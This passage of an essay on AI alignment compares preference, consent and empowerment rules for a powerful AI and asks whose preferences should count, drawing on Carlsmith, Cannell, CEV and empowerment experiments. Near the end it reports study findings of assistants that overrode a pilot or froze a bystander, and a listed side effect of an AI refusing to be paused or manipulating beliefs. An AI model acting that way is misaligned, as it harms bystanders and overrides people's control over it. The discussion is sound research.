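Hare's view is also compatible with the thesis because of his concession to the amoralist. Only Gewirth's argument seems to seriously challenge the thesis, and Kornai presents it as a way to avert some of the thesis's worst consequences. But Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at planning, and an agent that contradicts itself about rights might still plan superbly, like Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. To refute the thesis, Gewirth would have to show that this contradiction makes an agent worse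 at getting what it wants, which he doesn't try to do.

Gauthier's and Critch's arguments could persuade an agent with any goals, but they offer the least to those without power, which is a problem for humans who have become much weaker than the agents around them. Gewirth's and Hare's arguments would protect such people, but only from an agent already willing to judge impartially. Under Sotala's hypothesis, they are protected only if the agent has come to care about them. The principles also differ in content. Gewirth's requires agents to leave one another free and sometimes help, Hare's to weigh everyone's preferences, Gauthier's to keep fair bargains, and Critch's to ask before crossing a boundary. Minds that agreed on "respect" for these different reasons could still treat humans very differently.

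## Preference satisfaction, consent and empowerment compared

A mind that had decided to respect people would still have to work out what that requires. Most writers on the question have one of three rules in mind:

- *Preference satisfaction*: bring about what people want, giving weight to each person's wants.
- *Consent*: do not cross anyone's boundaries without permission.
- *Empowerment*: keep or widen the range of things people are able to do.

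In daily life, the rules of satisfying people's preferences, getting their consent and empowering them rarely conflict. Someone who pushes a stranger off a bench breaks all three. But a helper powerful enough to rebuild a coastline would soon face conflicts between them.

### A village and its harbour

Imagine a fishing village of 100 adults and a powerful helper that offers to build something on its coast for free, but has only enough stone for one project. It could build a harbour in a cove that belongs to Hanne. Sixty villagers, including Hanne, want the harbour, each with strength 2. The other forty, each with strength 4, want the cove left alone because they swim there and have scattered their parents' ashes on the water. The helper could instead build a small jetty in the next bay. The sixty want this with strength 1 each, and most of the forty don't mind. But the bay belongs to Olaf,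 one of the forty, who lives there to be alone and objects with strength 10.

Suppose also that each villager can currently spend the year in eight ways. The harbour would remove one of them, a summer of swimming in the cove, but add twenty-five, because larger ships would bring trade, visitors and jobs. The jetty would raise the total to sixteen. Researchers usually measure empowerment in bits, where each doubling of the options adds one bit, so eight options are 3 bits.

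| | Total of preferences | Does the owner agree? | Empowerment of each villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | no need to ask | 3 bits |
| Harbour in Hanne's cove | 60 × 2 − 40 × 4 = −40 | yes | 5 bits |
| Jetty in Olaf's bay | 60 × 1 − 10 = 50 | no | 4 bits |

Under the preference rule, the helper builds the jetty on Olaf's land against his will. Under the consent rule, it must stay out of Olaf's bay, but it may either build Hanne's harbour or go home. Under the empowerment rule, it builds the harbour, and forty people lose the place where they remember their parents, which counts as one option among eight.

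Other numbers would bring the rules together. If the forty minded the harbour only at strength 1, all three rules would allow it.

The rules also differ in what the helper has to know. To satisfy preferences, it must find out how much everyone cares. To respect consent, it must know who owns what and whether the owners have said yes. To empower people, it needs to understand how the village works but not what anyone wants, so it can't misread their preferences. This would be a great advantage, because the hopeful reply would no longer need premise 4, that the agent identifies people's preferences correctly.

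### Carlsmith on meddling

Carlsmith wants agents both to help others and to respect their boundaries, and *Being nicer than Clippy* shows how these aims can conflict. Nice agents help others on the others' own terms, at least when this requires little sacrifice. They also leave people alone in areas that are properly theirs, such as their bodies, homes and property. A *meddling preference* is a wish about what someone else does inside such an area.

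In the essay's main example, a sect of kind and law-abiding people want above all to make paperclips, which they stack in their garages and backyards. One neighbour, Alicia, listens to noise music, and another, Maria, collects stamps. By ordinary liberal standards, nobody on the street has grounds for complaint against anyone else, even if they find the paperclips pointless. But an agent that adds up preferences has to count the neighbours' disapproval of each other's hobbies. Suppose Alicia enjoys her music with strength 3, and forty neighbours who can't even hear it would still prefer that she gave it up, with strength 0.1 each. Their total of 4 outweighs her 3, so the agent takes away her headphones.

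A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that people also want to be free to do as they like at home, so a full count of preferences would include that preference. This would probably protect Alicia in most cases, but how well would depend on how strongly she objected to interference. A meek person would get less privacy than a touchy one, which is odd for something people usually think of as a right.

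Carlsmith thinks that preventing child abuse or genocide can justify crossing someone's boundaries, but that thinking their hobby wastes good matter is not enough. If a human woke up among peaceful aliens who used all their resources to make paperclips, with no suffering and little happiness, Carlsmith thinks the human should mostly leave them alone. If Critch's arguments about boundaries are right, many other minds would have reason to act the same way.

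### What consent takes for granted

A rule against crossing boundaries can't be applied until someone has decided where the boundaries are. Carlsmith asks when something becomes someone's, and whether wild animals have rights to their territory. The harbour raises the same problem. Suppose Hanne's breakwater would block the current that carries sand to a neighbour's beach, and the beach would be gone in ten years. Under the rule, Hanne needs the neighbour's permission only if the sand already belongs to the neighbour.

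Almost everything people do affects someone else, so requiring consent for every effect would let one objector stop any project. A consent rule therefore has to exempt some effects, but it would protect nobody if it exempted them all. A critic in the comments on Carlsmith's essay gives the example of residents who oppose dense housing because it would block their sunlight. The critic accepts that it would, but thinks giving in to them does more harm than good. Parents also override their children's wishes when they send them to school or have them vaccinated, and the critic argues that people tell this apart from abuse by looking at harm, not at boundaries.

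The critic also worries that an AI enforcing boundaries would encourage people to describe whatever they wanted as a boundary. The forty villagers, for instance, would do better to say that the harbour desecrates a grave than that they would miss the cove.

The baseline matters most for things that nobody has claimed yet. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would freeze everyone without touching anyone's body, home or land. Most people would say they already have a claim to daylight. But Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and it is much less clear whether people have a claim to the rest, or to other stars. Carlsmith thinks that distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense. On that baseline, an AI could take nearly everything in the universe without asking anyone. If instead everyone alive owned an equal share of all unclaimed resources, the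 AI would need permission for almost everything it did.

Sometimes the helper can't ask, because the people affected are infants, unconscious or not yet born. It may then rely on *hypothetical consent*, meaning what people would agree to under suitable conditions. What they would agree to depends on which conditions are chosen. Walzer, in *A Critique of Philosophical Conversation*, compares several imaginary discussions that philosophers have designed to produce agreement. John Rawls imagined people who choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it or what they value. Jürgen Habermas imagined speakers who know who they are but assert only interests that everyone could share. Walzer thinks that Rawls's speakers would make the world safe for individuals with plans of their own, while Habermas's would arrive at something closer to the common good. He thinks the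 design of each conversation largely determines its outcome, so there is hardly any need to hold it.

These designs can give very different answers in the village. Someone who didn't know which villager they were would have a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1 from the jetty, and a 1 per cent chance of being Olaf and losing 10. The average gain is 0.5, so someone who went by averages would agree. Rawls expected people in this position to guard against the worst outcome, which here would mean refusing. Habermas's speakers might decide that nobody should keep a whole bay to himself, or that nobody should build where families remember their dead. An agent free to choose among these designs could often get the answer it wanted, whereas if it simply asked Olaf, he would say no.

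### How much non-interference can import

Under the consent rule, as under Gewirth's principle, people have to provide the things they value, such as concert halls, for themselves, so how much of what they value survives depends on their resources.

Carlsmith continues the story of the paperclip sect. The members are clever, productive and well organized, and through honest trade and lawful politics they become more powerful than everyone else combined. They never harm anyone. People with other interests keep secure backyards that are enormous by today's standards, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste of potential, though very different from a future in which someone kills everybody and takes their property.

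How much this weakens the hopeful reply depends on the original worry. If the worry is that nothing of worth will survive, large, secure backyards are a good answer, because people could go on having friendships and string quartets in them for a very long time. The backyards don't help much if the worry is that we will lose most of what the future could have contained.

Carlsmith points out that a world could lose love, joy, beauty and even consciousness while property stayed safe and every law was democratic. Keeping these things requires agents who care about them and have enough power to act on that care. The consent rule doesn't ensure that such agents exist, or require anyone to rescue them. If a swimmer drowns off Hanne's cove while the helper watches, nobody has crossed the swimmer's boundaries unless she already had a claim to be helped.

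The boundaries might not last. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, lists several reasons people expect this. New technology might make attacking much easier than defending. An AI that needed allies could copy itself instead of cooperating with others. And an agent that respected boundaries only when doing so benefited it might outcompete one that always respected them. Byrnes takes no strong position on whether these fears are right.

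### Measuring what people can do

Empowerment seems to fix the main weakness of consent, because an agent that follows it has to help. The idea has an exact definition. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a goal that would suit almost any agent, natural or artificial. They defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel that runs from its actions to what it later senses. Later researchers often use the later state of the world instead:

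$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A$ is a sequence of the agent's actions and $S'$ is the state that follows. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits someone would learn about $S'$ by finding out which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways, $p(a)$, the agent might choose its actions.

If nothing happens by chance, $E$ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about, which is why the villagers' eight options came to 3 bits. Chance can reduce $E$. If a storm is going to wreck every boat tonight, a fisherman's choice of which boat to repair today makes no difference, so it adds nothing to his empowerment.

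The maximum is hard to compute, so many experiments use *effective empowerment*, which is based instead on the actions the person is likely to take. A man who could do anything with his mornings but always goes fishing has no effective empowerment in that respect, because an observer learns nothing new from his action. The measure therefore treats him much like a man who has no choice but to fish.

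### Cannell's case for empowerment

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that a safe AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values. Whatever people want in the long run, they will usually get more of it if they have more knowledge, health, wealth and influence. So an AI could concentrate on giving people these things and let them decide how to use them. Cannell also thinks it would be dangerous to build today's human values into a machine, because they may change a great deal over the next thousand years.

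In the comments, Cannell states the central claim mathematically. Let $V(w_t)$ be how good a person finds the world at time $t$, $P(w_t)$ be how much power the person has then, and $\beta$ be a discount factor just below 1, so that later times count slightly less. The claim is that, for a wide range of values $V$, the plan that maximizes $\sum_t \beta^t P(w_t)$ becomes the same as the plan that maximizes $\sum_t \beta^t V(w_t)$ as $\beta$ approaches 1.

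This is plausible for the early part of a plan. A future cellist and a future sailor might both start by earning money and staying healthy. But eventually the cellist has to stop saving and buy a cello, and a plan that maximizes power wouldn't include that purchase unless the cello brought more power. Commenters on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* objected that such an AI would have people accumulate resources without ever spending them. Cannell accepts that empowerment covers only the long term (hence the "almost" in the title) and suggests using learned human preferences for the short term, which reintroduces premise 4.

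*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes a related result. If rewards are spread evenly over all the states an agent might reach, the agent's effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward it can expect. So an assistant that knew nothing about someone's wants could still do that person some good. But thick values are not spread evenly, and assuming that they are leaves out the kind of detail that the hopeful reply is supposed to save. The forty villagers, for example, care about one particular cove, and twenty-five new ways to spend the year don't make up for losing it.

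People sometimes want fewer options, too. A commenter on Cannell's essay mentions tourists who go down in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. The forty villagers might want to sign a covenant that forbids anyone, including themselves, ever to build in the cove. An agent following the preference rule might help them draft it, and one following the consent rule would let Hanne sign it if she wished. An agent following the empowerment rule would try to talk them out of it.

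The same commenter cites an experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the designers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground. Cannell replied that the result depended on the settings and that the game was too short to be a fair test. If fuel were limited and there were years of work to do after landing, Cannell argued, a copilot optimizing for empowerment would land. That seems right about the game, but the AI's planning horizon is still difficult to choose. The commenter points out that an AI with too short a horizon hovers, while one with too long a horizon never lets people spend their money.

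Another commenter asked what such an AI would do if someone spent five hundred years climbing mountains and proving theorems, then decided they had lived long enough. Cannell answered that an AI devoted only to empowering that person would not want them to give up, though by then they might be powerful enough to ignore its wishes. Cannell also argued that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide. The commenter thought the AI should offer help and wait for permission, which adds the consent rule to the empowerment rule.

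### Experiments with empowering assistants

Cannell describes an early test by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant tried to widen the choices of a "leader" in a grid-shaped maze without knowing what the leader wanted. The assistant opened a door for the leader, and when it planned far enough ahead, it got out of the way so that the leader could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel to keep the leader out of a place with few exits.

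In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant. Such assistants often write too much, and the programmer then has to find and fix whatever they guessed wrong. The researchers used a language model to estimate how predictable each next stretch of code was in programs that people had written. They trained the assistant to supply the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold, and then stop. Beyond that point the program could go in several directions, so the assistant leaves the choice to the programmer.

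In one study, 18 programmers preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but they accepted them 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. In separate tests, Ellis and colleagues had a language model play the programmer. The model's success rate on difficult problems was on average 192 per cent higher with this assistant than with one trained by ordinary imitation.

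This is good evidence that people like assistants that leave the important decisions to them. It is weaker evidence about empowerment as a goal for a powerful agent. The assistant follows a rule about predictable text, which under certain assumptions approximates an upper bound on empowerment. It doesn't work out what the programmer will be able to do later. The experiment also involved only one person at a time, so nobody could lose out because someone else was helped.

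Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a second person. Their simulated world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each walk towards changing goals. An assistant helps only the user. The researchers trained some assistants to maximize the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Let $J_B$ be the bystander's effective empowerment added up over a whole run. The loss that an assistant causes is then

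$$D_B = J_B(\text{random assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}),$$

and the assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, with 100 layouts for each row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
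| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways, though nobody had told them to. One moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Others froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. The assistants that inferred goals, which come closest to satisfying one person's preferences, did this most. Yang and colleagues suspect that they treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The assistants that maximized empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, because their calculations were already based on the bystander moving at random. So the lower figure of 27 per cent isn't evidence of concern for the bystander.

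In one layout, the bystander began in a corner, trapped behind a box, and the assistant left the box where it was. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out. But the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant at all. This is another form of the baseline problem for consent, because whether the assistant harmed the bystander or merely failed to help depends on what it would otherwise have done.

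The obvious remedy is to count everyone's empowerment. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, and showed no significant change in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight and say there is no ground truth about whom to favour. So the empowerment rule needs weights, just as the sum of preferences does. *Whose preferences count* discusses how to set them, along with a dilemma that Carlsmith raises about benevolence.

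In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) try to build fairness into the measure of human power. They define a person's power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and combine everyone's power in a way that penalizes inequality and risk. The AI should raise this total "softly", favouring better options without always choosing the best one. Heitzig and Potham cautiously expect this to be safer than having an AI maximize utility directly.

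Their follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), also lists possible side effects. The AI might manipulate people's beliefs, take power from some people to give it to others, or sometimes refuse to let anyone pause it. Refusing a pause fits the goal, since people can do less while the AI is off, but it is hard to call that respect if they have asked it to stop. The mathematics for groups is also at an early stage. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) connects the information-theoretic measure with people's ability to reach their goals, but its proof covers only one human.

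### Whether the rules are neutral

Walzer doubts that rules of procedure can leave open what is worth having, as a thin principle is supposed to do. According to *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, Law & Liberty's review of his book on the subject, he argues that rules for free and equal discussion already contain much of a liberal or social democratic way of life. They assume that people regard one another as equals, claim a right to speak, and practise tolerance.

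Walzer's best example is the idea of a life plan. Rawls assumes that individuals plan their lives, and his imaginary choosers could not begin to choose without assuming this. But people in many societies have inherited their social positions, and others have lived more spontaneously. Walzer traces the idea of life as a career to the breakup of traditional communities, and he thinks force and fraud had as much to do with it as argument did.

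The three rules make similar assumptions about individuals. Under the consent rule, Hanne's signature would not be enough if the cove belonged to a lineage that included the dead, and it would be unclear whose would be. The empowerment rule treats an inherited duty to tend the cove as a restriction because it reduces what the person can do. Summing preferences counts each person's wants separately, so the village has no wishes beyond those of its members.

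Walzer believes that people across cultures share a minimal morality, which includes objections to tyranny, brutality and oppression of the poor. But he thinks it consists of features that recur in many thick moralities, and he denies that people can derive their thick values from it. This denial is compatible with importing thick values, since an agent can give people what they want without deriving the worth of a string quartet from its principle.

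Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, draw on Walzer in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* to argue against searching for a common core of morality that engineers could build into machines. They reject the idea that morality is a shared human core with local customs added on top. In their view, people grow up with one whole morality, feel violations of its local parts as strongly as violations of the parts that others share, and can't easily tell the local parts from the shared ones. A morality designed to please everyone would have to be thin, if it existed at all. Leibo and colleagues would rather study how groups with different thick moralities manage to live together, through courts, legislatures and everyday norms.

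They even call the goal of preventing AI from killing everyone a thick value, because people disagree about whether to spend money on it or on, say, caring for the sick. This seems to confuse sharing a goal with agreeing on how much to spend on it. Two people who disagree about the budget may both very much want to stay alive. If a powerful agent adopted a rule against killing people, the agent would bear the burden of following it, and few of the people it protected would object that the rule was culturally specific.

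Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue in a later essay, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025), that supposedly neutral principles always include assumptions from some particular tradition. Fairness, for example, can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort, or respect for an established hierarchy. So a designer who tells a machine to be fair is also giving it somebody's idea of fairness. (*Fairness when preferences conflict* deals with how to divide things.)

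But a rule can begin in one place and still suit people elsewhere. Accountants worldwide use numerals first developed in India without having to adopt Indian culture. Leibo and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some procedural norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes, are widely held, and that societies can defend these products of history because they help different groups coexist. The reviewer in Law & Liberty wants a firmer basis. Many cultures have permitted slavery and the abuse of conquered enemies, so the reviewer doubts that the shared minimum is as wide as Walzer thinks, and argues that natural rights take priority over other ways of life. That would protect more people, but it gives up any claim to neutrality. Carlsmith also concedes that liberalism isn't neutral.

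The hopeful reply then depends on whether people with other traditions could live under the rule, wherever it came from. Suppose a lineage does own the cove, its elders decide everything, and one daughter wants to leave with a share of the land. Under the consent rule, the helper can leave the lineage's customs alone, but it has to decide whether the share is already hers. Under the empowerment rule, it would probably help her leave, since leaving widens what she can do, and it would keep loosening the customs of everyone who stayed. Under the preference rule, it would weigh her wish against her elders' wishes, and they may greatly outnumber her.

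## Whose preferences count

The elders outnumber the daughter if the helper counts only the living members of the lineage and gives each the same weight. She would be outnumbered by far more if it also counted their ancestors, but she could win if it counted her descendants, who might be glad that she left. "Give people what they want" doesn't settle which count is right. Every thin principle therefore needs a *membership rule*, which specifies whose preferences matter and how much. In the sum $\sum_i w_i u_i(x)$, this rule sets the weights $w_i$. The consent rule likewise needs a list of beings whose permission matters, and the empowerment rule needs a list of beings whose options matter.

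### Why the principle does not choose its own members

Political theorists call a version of this the boundary problem. A group can vote on what to do, but it can't vote on who belongs to it without first having voters. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes this as "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

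Baum concludes that the designers of an AI that follows society's combined views can't let the AI decide whose views to include, because its decision would depend on whose views it started with. The choice matters even for a self-driving car, which will probably drive faster and pollute more if it learns how fast to drive from its passengers alone than if it also learns from the people who breathe the air outside.

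In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) thinks democratic theory can settle who should take part in a decision with the principle that everyone relevantly affected by it should have some influence over it. Suppose the American government holds a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon, and voters choose a site on the border because the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. The Mexicans obviously should have had a say, even though the vote looks perfectly democratic if only citizens count.

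That seems right about the bomb, but it gives less guidance to an agent that could rebuild the world. Such an agent affects everything within its reach, including shrimps, rivers and other machines. Arrhenius suggests that being relevantly affected means having interests at stake, so someone still has to decide which of these have interests. The agent's choice also determines who exists later, and therefore who is affected by it.

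### Carlsmith's dilemma

In an essay on benevolence, Carlsmith considers a person who wants to help others impartially but thinks that nothing is good or bad independently of what someone values, a view known as subjectivism. A helper who acts on their own idea of what is good for people imposes their will on them, but one who gives people whatever they want overall must serve whatever preferences happen to exist.

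Carlsmith illustrates the first half with a choice between two presents. A helper can either send Carlsmith on a luxury cruise or raise by five percentage points the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia, which Carlsmith won't live to see. Carlsmith wants the utopia and would be furious to get the cruise. In another example, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and her friend mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. The helper can give each of them five units of pleasure, or give Sally nine and her friend none. A helper that cares about total pleasure chooses the first option, which gives ten units instead of nine. But Sally and her friend both want the second, and they would still want it after careful thought.

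People often accept a little paternalism because they believe the helper knows what is really good for them. A subjectivist can't defend it that way. If a boy wants an Xbox and his grandmother buys him a guide to wildflowers, on this view there is no fact beyond their preferences about which present is better for him. Her preference prevails because she has the money. Carlsmith compares such a helper to Johnny Appleseed, the American known for planting apple trees, but imagines him planting them even for farmers who would rather have cherries.

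The obvious way to avoid this is to follow people's overall preferences, corrected for ignorance and error. Suppose, though, that paperclip makers in distant star systems want Earth to contain more paperclips, even though they will never meet anyone from Earth or find out how many it has. On this view, if there are enough of them, the helper should stop saving lives and build paperclip factories. Carlsmith also imagines a machine that keeps producing AIs with randomly chosen goals, while the helper rushes to rearrange its own part of the universe to suit them all.

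In the worst case, sadists want someone to suffer in a patch of desert they will never see. If the victim's wish not to suffer has strength 1,000 and each sadist's wish has strength 1, then 1,001 sadists are enough to condemn the victim. The helper could refuse to count sadists, but it took up everyone's preferences to avoid choosing between them by its own standards. The calculation would be the same if the victim were a conservationist who wanted the desert to stay sand, outvoted by distant beings who wanted it covered in paperclips.

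Counting only people's preferences about their own lives would exclude the sadists and the distant paperclip makers. But it would also exclude Carlsmith's wish for a utopia, most of what parents want for their children, and the forty villagers' wish that nobody build over their parents' ashes. Carlsmith puts this option under the first half of the dilemma, because the helper is again deciding which of a person's wishes deserve its help.

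Carlsmith reluctantly prefers the first half. He thinks helpers should admit that they have some idea of a good life and look for people who want what they have to offer, while leaning heavily towards giving the boy his Xbox. This is reasonable advice for humans, whose ideas of a good life overlap a great deal, but it is much less useful to the hopeful reply, which relies on the agent having no particular taste in human lives. An AI that loved paperclips might choose, from the presents people would accept, the ones that contained the most paperclips. If an AI instead had good taste in presents, it would already hold some thick values of its own.

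### Preferences without consciousness

Carlsmith imagines two versions of a paperclip maker. One lies awake picturing new paperclips and hoping that someone will make them, and Carlsmith would gladly make her a few. The other is a mobile factory that turns raw material into paperclips with great skill but feels nothing. Carlsmith has little wish to help it, but finds this hard to justify, because if preferences count because they are preferences, it is unclear why the factory should also have to be conscious.

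Whose preferences count depends partly on what a preference is. People often describe a system as wanting something because that helps them predict what it will do. In that sense, a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, a company wants a larger share of the market, and a forest fire wants to go uphill. Few people think any of these has a claim to get what it wants.

One explanation is that a thermostat has no point of view from which things could go well or badly. The philosopher Chris Heathwood makes a similar point about a chess computer, which tries to win but doesn't mind losing. However, a being may not have to feel pleasure or distress to count. David Chalmers, another philosopher, imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and have serious projects but never feel good or bad about anything. Killing one to save a few minutes on the way to work still seems very wrong.

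Other minds may not count only the preferences of conscious beings. An unconscious AI would have little reason to accept a rule that excluded it, and it might be unable to tell which other beings are conscious. If the rule instead counted every system that pursues goals, humans would be included, but their share of the total might be tiny. Premise 3 can therefore be technically true while doing humans almost no good.

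### Animals and infants

Large populations are already a problem when animals' preferences count. In the example of the house and the two chickens, Alice gave a human ten times a chicken's say and Bob gave them equal say. The world has roughly three chickens for every person, so if only humans and chickens counted, humans would have about 77 per cent of the total say (10/13) under Alice's rule but only 25 per cent under Bob's. There may be a billion insects for every person, so even if each insect had a millionth of a human's say, insects together would have a thousand times as much say as humanity.

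An animal, like Alice and Bob's house, can also benefit without having a say if those who do have a say care about it. But this is unreliable. Many people say they care about animals, yet factory farms keep billions of them in terrible conditions. Baum expects robots to take over much of the work on such farms. If the robots learned their values only from farm managers, they might treat the animals even worse than human workers do. If they also learned from the animals, they might find kinder ways to produce the same food or decide to let the animals go.

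The case of infants shows that having a say doesn't always protect someone. In his proposal *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) asks what would happen if an AI worked out what each infant would want, using only that infant's own mind. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult; that goal comes from its parents and its genes. An AI that faithfully developed the infant's existing wishes might produce a very powerful baby. Yudkowsky thinks most people would see this as a disaster, but allows that a later civilization might disagree.

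Other people's wishes for infants thus seem to need to count alongside the infants' own. Older children are in a different position. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, as Baum notes, and elections exclude them on the grounds that they can't judge well enough. Baum thinks excluding them may do limited harm while their parents have a say, because parents usually care a great deal about their children. This reasoning doesn't extend to chickens, whose parents can't vote.

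### Yudkowsky's choice of living humans

CEV counts the preferences of all living humans, and only theirs. (*Correcting preferences for ignorance and error* explains how the AI would work out what these people would want if they knew more.) The main argument for this rule is that it gives people less reason to fight over who controls the AI.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues for including everyone by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers are about to build a superintelligence and are worried about making a mistake. They ask what they would advise an atheist American Jew to do in their position. He wouldn't listen if they told him to follow the Qur'an. The best advice he might accept is to include the whole world, so they should do the same. This is a good argument for including one's human enemies, but it doesn't extend to animals, because they can't give such advice.

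Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out:

- People might be wrong to think that mammals matter in this way. If mammals do matter, humans who knew more would realize it, and the AI would protect them anyway.
- The wishes of an animal that knew more and thought faster could be very strange. Such animals might choose to become god-emperors who rule over other suffering animals.
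- Many people don't care about animals and would object to sharing control with them. Those who do care can use their own share of influence to protect them.

Arbital admits that the AI's builders could use the first two reasons to leave out everyone else on Earth, since other humans might also have strange wishes, and the builders would include them later if that were right. So the argument depends mostly on the third reason, which also explains why CEV leaves out the dead. The physicist Leo Szilard might deserve a say, but he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us", and the living can always decide to include him.

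But by that reasoning, CEV could also leave out young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, since they can't make trouble either. Arbital includes them, mainly because ignoring powerless living people would be "jerkish". It adds that they will be around in the future that the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that "everyone alive" is a simple line to draw. These reasons apply just as well to animals, except for the relatives' feelings and the simplicity of the line.

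Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, makes this objection and proposes a version of CEV for all sentient beings. Moret compares the usual version with one that consults only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Men who thought carefully might well treat women fairly, but women would be foolish to rely on that. Relying on human goodwill is even riskier for animals, given how humans have treated them. Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because wrongly leaving out a being that suffers could lead to enormous harm, especially if a future civilization created vast numbers of digital minds.

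This proposal would count predators' preferences, some of which might be unpleasant. Moret answers that it would count their prey's preferences too, and that few are stronger than the wish to escape intense suffering. This would help in many cases, but the result would still depend on how many individuals hold each preference and how strongly, as the sadists in the desert show. Moret also isn't sure that anyone should try to build the wider version. A mistake in a system designed to take digital minds into account might create huge numbers of suffering ones, and people who strongly prefer the human version might react in ways that leave animals worse off.

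Yudkowsky's rule allows the group whose preferences count to grow or shrink. Under *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the humans who count at the start could later give chimpanzees citizenship, much as men gave women the vote. Yudkowsky also describes it as a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would agree to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent.

Arbital takes up a related worry, that 90 per cent of people might, even after reflection, approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. It suggests letting those who contributed to the project veto the result, but not edit it. If they did, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If they vetoed that result too, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it gives the contributors a special say and excludes some wishes because of their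 content, as Carlsmith's helper had to do with the sadists.

An unsigned comment on the Arbital entry doubts that equal weight for the living is even an obvious compromise. A rich person might prefer weights that match people's present influence. A traditionalist might count everyone who has ever lived, and someone with many children might count future generations. The comment points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator, who are the people most able to fight over the outcome. (*Fairness when preferences conflict* discusses whether bargaining power should affect anyone's share.)

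### Beings who could exist

CEV leaves out people who haven't been born, and this could decide whether some of them ever exist. Baum gives the example of posthumans, people whom technology has changed so much that they are no longer quite human. If most living humans would rather stay as they are, an AI that considers only living humans' preferences may never let posthumans exist. An AI that also considered posthumans' preferences would have to weigh their wish to exist.

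But counting everyone who could exist leads to odd results. Suppose Carlsmith has enough steel for 1,000 paperclips and is deciding whether to build a conscious paperclip maker, which would use up 400 paperclips' worth. The paperclip maker would want as many paperclips as possible and wouldn't care whether she exists, so the kindest thing to do for her is to make 1,000 paperclips and never build her. Counting her means counting infinitely many other possible beings too. They include beings with every possible goal, and perhaps, for each of them, another being who wants the opposite. Adding up their preferences might give no answer.

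A helper could instead count beings only in the futures where they exist. It might then fill the universe with tiny minds whose only wish, that two plus two should equal four, is always satisfied. If it tried only to avoid unsatisfied preferences, it would do best to make sure that nobody existed, because even a utopia where someone once gets a paper cut contains an unsatisfied preference.

Counting only those who already exist avoids all this, but a thoughtful agent might not stick to it. In the discussion of Soares's essay on cosmopolitan values, Paul Christiano argued that an AI might care at least slightly about the preferences of weak beings that already exist. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that such concern might not survive much reflection. The AI might see no reason to favour the beings that happened to be alive in 2022 over others that could have been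 alive and seemed better. It might still care about something like humans, but prefer an idealized version to the real ones. Habryka thought it more likely than not that he would come to a similar view himself.

Christiano answered that this is a prediction about what humans would want if they thought for a long time, and he didn't believe it. He thought people would not lose 99 per cent of their kindness towards existing beings just by reflecting, and that most people would be surprised to hear otherwise. This is plausible, since parents who learn that they could have had a cleverer child rarely wish to exchange the one they have.

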